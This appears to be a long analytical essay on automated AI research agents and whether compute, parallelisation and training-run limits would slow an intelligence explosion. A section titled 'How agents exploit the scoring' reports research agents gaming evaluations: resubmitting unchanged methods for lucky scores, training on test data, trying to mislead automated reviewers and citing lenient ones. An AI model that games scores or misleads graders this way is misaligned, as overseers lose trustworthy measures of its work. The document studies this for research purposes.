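Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, came closer to open-ended research by training a model to propose any kind of change to a program that trains a small language model. An automated system coded each idea and ran it for 25 minutes on eight GPUs. Each round tested 128 ideas, so running them all at once took 1,024 GPUs.

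Over 68 rounds, the average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best idea in each round did not improve. Failed experiments scored zero and the unmodified program would have scored about 0.31, so the average proposal was still worse than no change. By the end, 119 of the 128 ideas used one of two simple changes, compared with 51 at the start. The model had also begun to think for less time before answering, probably because complicated ideas failed more often.

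The algorithm raised the average score, as it was designed to, but research depends on the best ideas. Suppose safe ideas always bring a 1 per cent gain, while ambitious ones bring 20 per cent once in fifty tries and otherwise nothing. The safe ideas have the higher average (1 per cent against 0.4), but a laboratory that can run fifty experiments should try the ambitious ones.

Si and colleagues had more success with a search that left the models' weights unchanged. They showed leading models the results of earlier experiments and asked for better ideas. Within ten rounds, the search cut the training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, although the human record was 2.1 minutes. On a second task, teaching a small model mathematics, it raised accuracy from 48.0 to 69.4 per cent, slightly above the 68.8 per cent reached by the best student on a Stanford course.

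Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch program works in a similar way, with five-minute training runs. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on a personal website, about 20 of some 700 changes survived. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by 11 per cent and also improved a model twice as deep. Si and colleagues did not test whether their best ideas worked on larger models.

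### Predicted results

If a model could predict the results of experiments, researchers could skip many of them. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and others in which models predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts.

Yang and colleagues trained agents on tasks from Kaggle, a site that hosts data science competitions, using predicted scores as rewards. A copy of the agent's original model predicted how each solution would score. They also ran about a tenth of the groups of solutions to get actual scores. They compared these with the predictions to correct the predictor's systematic errors, and gave the actual scores more weight when the predictions were poor. The table shows the results for their larger agent, which has 9 billion parameters.

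| Source of the reward | GPU-hours for training | Average percentile among competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments only | 1,174 | 18.8 |
| Predictions only | 330 | 16.1 |
| Predictions plus about a tenth of the experiments | 349 | 21.6 |

Training on predictions alone took little compute but produced a worse agent, and the paper proves that further training cannot remove the effect of a systematic error in the predictions. Adding a few real experiments solved this with little extra compute. The mixture scored higher than training on real experiments alone, but this may be partly due to chance, because the paper's theory predicts that the two will eventually perform equally well.

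Predicting the results of frontier research is probably harder than predicting Kaggle results. Kaggle solutions mostly combine known methods, and a predictor is likely to be least reliable on methods unlike any it has seen, for which experiments would be most informative. Prediction would also save too little compute on the largest episodes. If it replaced nine-tenths of the week-long experiments in the cost table, the rest would still take 1.7 billion GPU-hours.

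### Grading with rubrics

If a program cannot score the work, another model can grade it. Falck and colleagues made 310 tasks from 100 published papers by removing one results figure at a time. Their agent, Faraday, has one hour on a seventh of a GPU to reproduce the missing figure, often by running a smaller version of the original experiment. For each task, one model writes a grading rubric without seeing the missing figure. Another model then grades Faraday's figure, code and conduct, including whether the experiment tests the paper's claim.

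The training algorithm averages three gradings of each episode to reduce noise. The grader also estimates how much each step contributed to the result, so the algorithm can credit some decisions more than others.

Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60 per cent of the tasks from fields it had not trained on. The same kind of grader produced these scores and the training rewards, so Faraday may partly have learned to produce work that such a grader scores highly. Human experts preferred Faraday's work to that of both rivals in 29 of 41 comparisons. But Falck and colleagues had picked cases in which the grader's scores strongly favoured Faraday, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer its work overall.

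They also measured agreement between rankings on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Agreement was 0.66 between two rankings by the grader, 0.30 between two by human experts, and only 0.19 between the grader and the experts. These were difficult cases, chosen because the grader disagreed with a simpler grader. Still, a grader can be consistently wrong, and training would then reinforce its mistakes.

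*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns of systematic errors in AI research that neither people nor agents notice. Averaging more gradings would not remove an error that every grading shares.

### What carries over from coding

Training a model to code well might not be enough to make it good at research. Faraday offers some evidence, because it gives its programming work to OpenAI's Codex. Before its research training, the same model scored lowest of all the systems tested at replicating research, even though it had the same access to Codex.

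Falck and colleagues also tried to improve Codex's own work with better instructions. Over 24 rounds, another model read Codex's attempts and rewrote Codex's prompt to warn against the mistakes in them. This barely helped, so Codex seems to have lacked something that instructions could not easily supply.

Better coding models can still make a trained research agent more effective. Faraday trained mostly with a weaker version of Codex, and its results improved when a stronger version replaced it. A laboratory could therefore train an agent's research judgement once and keep some of the benefit as coding models improve.

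### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic's earlier experiment on supervising stronger models showed how well agents can do when they have a clear score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that try to correct unwanted behaviour in models, such as deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The paper covers ten such failures, most of which already had public benchmarks.

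For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier work, propose a training method and train a small model with it for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The overall score was the geometric mean of the improvements, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The program also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

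The scores rose steadily for all ten failures. The leading methods also beat the untrained model on benchmarks that the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents tried 1,601 methods. Training with all of them would take about 800 GPU-hours, which a cluster of 1,000 GPUs supplies in less than an hour.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop a method for one of seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not call this a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score is also biased upwards because it was the best of about 150 noisy scores. Starting the agents from a researcher's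 idea gave no better results than letting them choose their own.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. But Sonnet had been optimising for that audit, so the score may overstate how much the model's behaviour improved in general.

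These agents found better methods by searching and were not trained on the results. The study therefore shows how much research is possible with a quick score, but not how to train an agent for work without one. People had also chosen the failures and the benchmarks. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, their gains did not generalise, so the choice of measurements mattered a lot.

### How agents exploit the scoring

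Most research benchmarks score work by a metric such as prediction error, accuracy or leaderboard rank. Others use human reviewers or a model with a rubric. All of these methods can give high scores to work that isn't good research.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score. In others, the agent imitated the benchmark in its training data or tried to mislead the automated reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. The true rate may be higher, since the AI monitors that detected the cheating could have missed some cases.

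The rate depends on the task and its safeguards, so 2.4 per cent is a poor guide to the rate on other benchmarks. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes agents in PostTrainBench, a test of training language models, that trained on the test data or submitted models others had already tuned. The essay also reports that stronger models exploit the scoring more often and more subtly. Reviewers can also be a weak point. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents in the shadow evaluations gave too much weight to the most lenient of their AI reviewers and cited its verdict in their final reports.

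Exploits matter more when the score is also a training reward. Suppose seven honest attempts each score 0.3 and one dishonest attempt scores 1. The dishonest attempt is about 0.61 above the group's average and each honest one is about 0.09 below it, so training makes cheating more likely. An exploit that starts out rare can then become common unless the developers catch it.

Falck and colleagues suggest that grading whole episodes afterwards may be harder for an agent to manipulate than a fixed test, because the agent has no fixed target. They have not shown that this would still hold with more training.

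### Delay or unevenness

Poor feedback has clearly made research agents better at some tasks than others so far. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by the team behind the shadow evaluations, contrasts the agents' failures in those evaluations with their progress on tasks where success is easy to verify. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that it can't, based on early evidence from a new test called InnovationEval.

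Agents with uneven abilities could still speed up research a good deal, because much of the work of improving a model can be usefully scored. Redwood Research's *trust me bro just one more rl scale* argues that better training tasks probably won't push AI progress above its existing trend, but that this trend should still make AI research substantially more productive, even if agents handle only self-contained, easily verified tasks.

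If agents could not learn a fifth of research because it had no usable score, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to fivefold. Chen and colleagues expect a milder version in alignment research. Some failures may appear only when a model works for days, so each test of a remedy would take far longer than 30 minutes. Progress would then slow once the agents had dealt with the failures that are quick to measure.

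The length of any delay depends largely on whether judgement learned from short experiments carries over to long ones. Falck and colleagues gave Faraday eight tasks that they expected to need up to eight hours and eight GPUs, and it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on five. This is encouraging but very weak evidence, because if the two agents were equally good, Faraday would still win at least five of the eight tasks 36 per cent of the time. Also, nobody had checked the grader against human judgement on tasks of that size.

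People learn to run long projects from far fewer than 100,000 examples. A doctoral student may complete only a handful of projects, with advice from a supervisor and years of reading. AI agents may not need billions of GPU-hours if they can learn as efficiently as people do from written research, past experiments and detailed criticism. The training methods tested so far still rely on thousands of attempts, which favours the parts of research that a company can test quickly and cheaply.

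## Compute for experiments

Even quick, small experiments need chips, and automating the researchers doesn't add any. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, imagine a million AIs doing AI research, each better than the best human researchers. If they shared 100,000 GPUs, each would have a tenth of one. An experiment that needs eight GPUs for eight hours would use up an AI's share for about 27 days, although the AI might have written the code in minutes. The AIs also need chips to run on, which leaves even fewer for experiments.

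Laboratories already use a great deal of compute for experiments. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to them, according to media reports cited in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 per cent of the company's research and development compute that year. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, add evidence for this pattern from the stock market listings of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The remaining research and development compute goes to experiments of various sizes, synthetic data and models that the companies never release.

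Sceptics argue that a million automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for experimental results. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson calls this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, though he thinks one is plausible.

### A ceiling on research output

Economists often use a constant-elasticity production function to describe how two inputs combine. For AI research, it is:

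research output = [w × C^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

C is experiment compute and L is research labour, whether from people or AI, and both equal 1 at today's level. The weight w sets how much compute matters relative to labour. With equal weights (w = 0.5), 1 per cent more of either would help equally today. The exponent ρ (rho) determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Kwa's formula has different inputs, which are coding and a researcher's other work.

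Suppose compute stays fixed while labour grows without limit. If ρ is negative (σ below 1), L^ρ shrinks to zero and output approaches a ceiling of w^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7 times today's output. If ρ is 0 (σ = 1), the function becomes C^w × L^(1−w) and output has no ceiling. With equal weights, a hundred times the labour then gives ten times the output.

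| ρ | σ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 100,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 10 | 316 | no limit |

The value of −0.4 comes from researchers at Epoch AI, whom Davidson quotes. They based it on a 2014 study of American manufacturing, which put σ between labour and capital at 0.7. They concluded that a software-driven acceleration would end before efficiency had risen tenfold. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings of roughly 2 to 100.

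Even a ceiling of 5.7 would allow a burst of progress. Suppose efficiency would otherwise double in six months, and β is 0.5, so that each doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the last. If unlimited labour suddenly made progress 5.7 times as fast, the company would get five doublings in about a year, a 32-fold gain. By then new ideas would be so much harder to find that progress would have slowed to its original pace.

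The ceiling also depends on the weights, and equal weights may give labour too much weight. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total costs for 2025 at $9.7 billion, based on projections made late in the year. This included $4.1 billion for research and development compute and $2.7 billion for serving customers. Even if all the rest had paid for researchers, compute would have made up 59 per cent of the research budget. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of compute's share is two thirds. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, the weights should match these shares, and a weight of two thirds on compute lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.8.

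Compute also changes the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition by putting the production function into the Jones equation and holding compute fixed. If σ is above 1, r must still exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r × (1 − w) must exceed 1, so r must exceed 3 if compute's weight, w, is two thirds. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models are all above 1 but below 3.

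If σ is below 1, research output levels off, and progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

Whitfill and Wu also made what they describe as the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They assume AI was not yet contributing to research labour in that period.

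The method relies on how companies respond to prices. When chips become cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily substitute compute for labour should buy much more compute per employee, while one that can't should keep roughly the same mix. If each company chooses the cheapest mix, σ is the percentage rise in compute per employee for each 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of compute.

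The data involved a lot of guesswork. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a company database, and included staff who do no research. Wages for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years came from financial statements, and the team filled the gaps from job adverts, salary websites and news reports. They priced compute at the rental rate of the GPUs each company was probably using, adjusted for speed.

Research compute was the weakest measure. The team estimated training compute from each company's published models and assumed that research compute was always a third of it, because a news report had given that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, with 90 per cent going to experiments, implies a ratio of nine to one, which is 27 times as high, though the two figures may define research differently. Using the wrong ratio would bias σ only if the true ratio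 had changed over the decade.

Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ in two ways. The first treats total research compute as the input and gives 2.58. At that value, if compute prices halved, a company would buy about six times as much compute per employee. Labour and compute would be close substitutes, and research output would have no ceiling.

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. The input is the number of such experiments a company can afford, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. Chips became much cheaper over the decade, but training runs grew so fast that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive. This version gives an estimate of −0.10 for σ. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour would achieve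 nothing without more experiments.

| Data and method | σ with total research compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, which is true of the right-hand column. In the left-hand column, however, a different way of calculating prices moves σ from well above 1 to slightly below it, so output would have a ceiling. With equal weights, that ceiling would be more than 300 times today's output.

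Each observation covers one company in one year, and 11 of the 27 come from DeepMind. Over the decade, compute became cheaper and training runs grew enormously, so it is hard to tell which caused companies to use more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu note that if total research compute were the right input, adding training compute should not have changed the estimate. The estimate changed a great deal, which counts against the version that uses total research compute.

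The second version also has a problem, because research compute in the data is always a third of training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. The estimate therefore depends entirely on how headcounts moved with prices after accounting for growth in training compute. It provides almost no evidence about what happens when a laboratory can run more or fewer large experiments. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems right.

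### Replies to the objection

There is so little direct evidence on AI research that much of the case for a low ceiling rests on estimates from manufacturing. Davidson argues that these estimates may not apply to AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

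Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods. Charles Jones has suggested that firms can't make good use of a sudden influx of workers at first, but eventually invent production methods that suit the new mix. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AIs could reorganise research in days or weeks. That may be optimistic, since the AIs would have to run experiments to find out which small experiments to trust.

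The production function also implies implausibly slow progress in the past. With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, today's researchers would progress 26 times more slowly with a hundredth of today's compute, and about 1,900 times more slowly with a ten-thousandth. Training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, so if experiment compute has grown at the same rate, laboratories had a ten-thousandth of today's amount only about six years ago. Ideas were easier to find then, but that would offset only a small part of the slowdown. If efficiency has tripled every year and β is 0.5, easier ideas would have made progress only 27 times as fast.

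The simple function with a low σ and total compute as its input is hard to reconcile with the history of hiring. If equal weights describe only today's mix of labour and compute, as a defender could say, the function implies that compute was so scarce six years ago that extra researchers were nearly useless. Laboratories were hiring researchers at high salaries then, so they evidently disagreed. The version based on near-frontier experiments fits better, because the number of those experiments has changed much less.

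Researchers could also get more from the compute they have by ending failing experiments early, designing better ones or using smaller ones. If they could reliably predict a full-sized result from a run a thousandth of the size, the same chips would support a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed gain of this kind doesn't change the condition for an explosion. To change it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small runs.

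Davidson expects such methods to be powerful, and finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up progress less than tenfold. He puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, based mostly on his own judgement and informed by conversations with AI researchers. He adds that values in this range make little difference until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude, but this understates the difference. With 1,000 times the labour, research output rises about 10-fold if ρ is −0.2 and 32-fold if it is 0.

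Small experiments help only if they reveal what works in large models. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. The Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale, is an example. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms.

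Davidson replies that laboratories can run fewer near-frontier experiments than they could ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This is a good argument against a strict limit, but it is weaker than it looks because much of the measured progress depended on larger training runs, and runs could not keep growing for long on a fixed stock of chips.

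Davidson also argues that researchers can improve AI in several ways. Some, such as improving the data or the programs built around a model, may need fewer large experiments. Automated researchers would favour whichever approach made the best use of plentiful labour. Allowing for all this, he gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that better software could increase effective compute 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware.

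### When software makes experiments cheaper

The ceilings above assume that a fixed stock of chips can run a fixed number of experiments. But if a better algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, a laboratory can train twice as many such models on the same chips. Forethought notes that algorithmic improvements have made experiments more efficient in the past. This would mean Whitfill and Wu understated how fast the compute needed per experiment fell, and correcting for it would bring their estimate of 2.58 closer to 1, though not below it.

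An alternative model leaves out the constant-elasticity function and holds only the number of chips constant. It asks how far better software raises the output of those chips, both as researchers and as a place to run experiments:

new ideas per year = experiments^a × AI labour^b × A^(1−β)

Suppose AI labour grows in proportion to efficiency, A, and the number of experiments grows as A^c. If c is 1, doubling efficiency doubles the number of experiments, and if c is 0, efficiency has no effect on that number. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(ac+b−β), so progress accelerates if ac + b exceeds β.

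If a = b = 0.3 and β = 0.5, progress at a laboratory that keeps the same chips could slow down or speed up, depending on c. If experiments keep needing the same amount of compute (c = 0), ac + b is only 0.3, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 15 per cent longer than the last. If the compute they need falls as fast as efficiency rises (c = 1), ac + b is 0.6, and each doubling takes 7 per cent less time than the last.

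This model multiplies the two inputs, so it assumes that σ is 1. Putting the constant-elasticity function back into the equation shows what happens at other values of σ. The table keeps β at 0.5, gives labour and experiments equal weights, and sets λ for the two together at 0.6.

| σ between labour and experiments | Condition for acceleration in the long run | Smallest c that meets it |
|---|---|---|
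| Below 1 | 0.6 × c > 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Exactly 1 | 0.3 + 0.3 × c > 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Above 1 | 0.6 > 0.5 | 0 |

If σ is below 1, the number of experiments eventually limits the pace of progress, because it grows more slowly than labour. But it no longer imposes a fixed ceiling, and a software intelligence explosion is possible if the compute needed per experiment falls fast enough. A low σ seemed to rule this out when the number of experiments was assumed to be fixed.

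No good estimate of c exists. Epoch AI warns that software progress may not substantially reduce the compute that experiments need. Experiments consist largely of training runs, while AI labour comes from running finished models, so software that reduces the compute needed to run models could add many AI researchers without adding many experiments.

The near-frontier version is even less favourable. If a laboratory always trains the largest model its chips allow, better algorithms make that model more capable, but the training run and experiments close to it in size still need as much compute as before, so c is 0. The laboratory could avoid this by keeping the capability of its models fixed for a while and training them on fewer and fewer chips. Experiments would then need less compute, AI labour would become more plentiful, and the laboratory could return to larger runs later with a far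 bigger workforce. But AI would not learn to do new research tasks in the meantime, so the plan would work only if it could already do nearly all of them. Tadepalli's model, which requires gains in both efficiency and capability, does not settle whether the plan would be worthwhile, because Tadepalli leaves the division of compute between its uses to future research.

### Measuring substitution

Surveying research managers, the cheapest method that Cunningham and colleagues suggest, would measure σ poorly. Suppose a manager expects output to double if staff and compute both double. With equal weights, doubling staff alone would raise output 1.38-fold if σ is 0.71 (ρ = −0.4), 1.41-fold if σ is 1 and 1.47-fold if σ is 2.58. Nobody can guess output precisely enough to tell these values apart. The survey would be more useful for estimating the weights, which also matter.

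An experiment would have to change the ratio of labour to compute much more. With 100 times the labour, output would rise about 4-fold, 10-fold or 35-fold for the same three values. A laboratory could not hire 100 times as many people for a trial, but it could run 100 times as many AI agents on a problem they can already work on alone.

A trial could also cut teams' compute, which would be cheaper still. Ho and Whitfill propose randomising only the compute budgets. A team with a tenth of its usual compute would produce 24 per cent of its usual output if σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is 0.71 (ρ = −0.4), 32 per cent if σ is 1 and 46 per cent if σ is 2.58. Research output is noisy, so distinguishing between these values would take many teams. The trial would also have to last long enough for the teams to change how they work. If it ended after a few weeks, it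 would probably make compute look like more of a bottleneck than it is.

Laboratories could provide useful evidence without running a trial. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much compute they use for experiments, by area of research and over time. Those figures would replace the fixed one-third ratio in Whitfill and Wu's data. Ho and Whitfill suggest checking whether software advances come mainly from the companies with the most compute or repeatedly from the same researchers. If a few people kept making discoveries regardless of where they worked or how many chips they had, compute would look less like the bottleneck.

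A laboratory could estimate c by repeating a fixed set of old experiments every year with its latest software and recording how much compute it needs to reach the same conclusions. It would also have to check those conclusions in larger models.

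## Training time, chips and power

A laboratory with unlimited chips would still have to wait for results. If ten experiments take a week each, and each depends on the result of the one before, the series takes ten weeks no matter how many researchers work on it.

With extra chips, the laboratory can shorten the series, but only by running experiments it turns out not to need. If each experiment has two possible results, and each result calls for a different follow-up, the laboratory can get three weeks of results in one week by running the first experiment together with both possible second ones and all four possible third ones. This takes seven experiments instead of three. Getting all ten weeks of results in one week would take 1,023. Real experiments can have far more than two possible results, and researchers often think of the next experiment only after seeing the last result.

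### Limits on parallel work

Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the standard growth models leave out such limits. Trammell contrasts research with production, where twice the workers, machines and land can produce at least twice the goods because the second set can copy the first. A second research team that copies the first adds almost nothing, since two papers describing the same algorithm are worth no more than one. More researchers help only as far as a laboratory can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

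The Jones equation allows for duplicated work through λ, but it sets no upper limit on speed. With λ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast, so a year of progress would take a little over two hours. Trammell finds such extrapolation implausible. He points out that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

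His model therefore puts a ceiling on research effort:

useful research effort = the smaller of (effort available) and (effort that current tools can put to use at once)

He calls these tools "parallelization technology". They include software that coordinates teams of AI agents and, in the factory, a simulator accurate enough to test many changes at once. The ceiling rises as these tools improve.

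If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual conclusions hold. If it rises somewhat more slowly, an explosion still occurs, but at a slower pace. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

The earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 shows how small the margin between speeding up and slowing down can be. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, and the company needs 1.78 times as many for the next doubling to take as long as the last. If it can use all of them, each doubling takes 7 per cent less time than the one before. If the number it can use rises only 1.9-fold, each takes 4 per cent less time. If it rises only 1.7-fold, each takes 3 per cent longer and progress slows.

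Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. Automation could change this because the workforce would grow so fast. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand the AI workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much, so laboratories and universities had far longer to learn how to use them.

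AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything the others know, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a lot, but only once. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, though developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

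Automated researchers would also think faster than people, which would remove some of the delay. The essay *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares imaginary laboratories with the same total compute. It argues that anyone who expects a laboratory with much less time and fewer researchers to make much less progress should also expect one with many fast automated researchers to make much more. This is reasonable as an argument about thinking time, but faster thinking shortens only the gaps between experiments, not the experiments themselves. If a cycle consists of one day of thought and coding followed by a week of training, instant thought and coding would cut it from eight days to seven.

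Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises. In Naam's experiments, adding more agents to a team brought smaller and smaller gains, which suggests that a ceiling exists for a single hard problem. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a task such as the NanoGPT speedrun for a fixed period, to find the point where extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far that point moves. He still thinks automated research will probably produce an explosion, and claims only that nobody can forecast its timing without knowing how fast the ceiling rises.

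### How short a training run can be

The longest wait in AI research is usually the training run for a new model, which can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. They also calculate that if r stays between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else gets in the way, progress will be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. At that speed, the field would make two and a half years of progress at today's pace during a three-month run, and the new model would be badly out of date by the time it was finished.

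Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson answer this objection in their report for Forethought. Companies choose how long to train by weighing the value of finishing early against the price of computing and how fast they expect that price to fall. If models went out of date within weeks, companies would choose shorter runs. They could also improve existing models with better prompts, better programs around them and short rounds of fine-tuning.

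When a new training run is necessary, better algorithms can make it shorter. Eth and Davidson consider a two-month run and suppose that training becomes 30 times as efficient. The company could use the whole gain to train a more powerful model, or it could cut the run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for the model. The table shows this and other ways of dividing the gain on the same chips. The last column is based on Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 ECI points.

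| Length of the new run | Effective compute, compared with the old run | Gain in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 30-fold | 22 |
| 30 days | 15-fold | 18 |
| 20 days | 10-fold | 15 |
| 6 days | 3-fold | 7 |
| 2 days | the same | 0 |

The 20-day run achieves about two thirds of the possible gain in a third of the time. Shortening a run sacrifices little capability at first, because capability rises with the number of doublings and halving the run loses only one doubling.

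This assumes that less computation means less time, which isn't always true. Training adjusts the model's weights in a long series of updates, each starting from the result of the one before. An algorithm that needs fewer updates shortens the run directly. One that needs less arithmetic per update shortens it only if the chips can finish the smaller updates proportionately faster, and at some point communication between chips takes up most of the time.

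Eth and Davidson add that if each run is somewhat shorter than the last, training time could eventually approach zero, but this requires the cuts to stay large. A two-month run would shrink towards zero if every run were 10 per cent shorter than the one before, but would never fall below about 49 days if the cuts halved each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5.

Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time for one trip round the feedback loop falls rapidly towards zero. If it does, even equal improvements in each generation would be enough. For example, if the first training run took 60 days and each later run took half as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 120 days. Ord thinks a period of faster-than-exponential progress would probably end when companies could no longer shorten the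 loop.

### What retraining costs in time

Davidson tried to estimate the delay from retraining in a rough research note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In his median case without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. With retraining, the company must also halve the length of its training runs, which takes a sixth doubling, so the acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. In a very aggressive case, retraining raises the number of doublings from one to two.

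He also built a spreadsheet model in which AI has just automated all AI research and software initially improves about ten times as fast as today. Half the compute goes to finding better algorithms and the other half to continuous training. The table shows how many months pass before the formula's software level becomes infinite, though real software would reach some limit first. The lower rows also assume faster progress at the start.

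| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run lasts 30 days | First run lasts 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the spreadsheet, retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, a much larger increase than 20 per cent. The results differ because the two methods use different assumptions about the years before full automation. The 20 per cent figure is based on companies gradually shortening their training runs as progress speeds up, so runs are already short when AI takes over the last research tasks. In the spreadsheet, AI takes over while runs still last a month or more.

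The delay therefore depends on how suddenly automation arrives. Coding and experiments are being automated step by step, which makes the smaller figure more likely, but companies still do training runs of three months or more, which shows that they have not yet begun to shorten them much. Neither calculation includes improvements that need no retraining, which would reduce the delay. The 20 per cent figure also assumes that the company can spread training over its chips well enough. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training would hold back progress. On the existing arguments, training time looks much more likely to stretch an explosion from months to a year or two than to prevent one.

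### When training compute grows more slowly

Effective compute grows with both training compute and software efficiency, so faster software progress alone speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor. Training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year, or 2.2 doublings, and pretraining efficiency about threefold a year, or 1.6 doublings. If training compute stopped growing, software would have to improve 2.4 times as fast to keep effective compute growing at its present rate.

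The table shows how fast effective compute would grow in various cases, measured in doublings per year and divided by today's rate.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Software at today's pace | Software twice as fast | Software five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 3.3-fold | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
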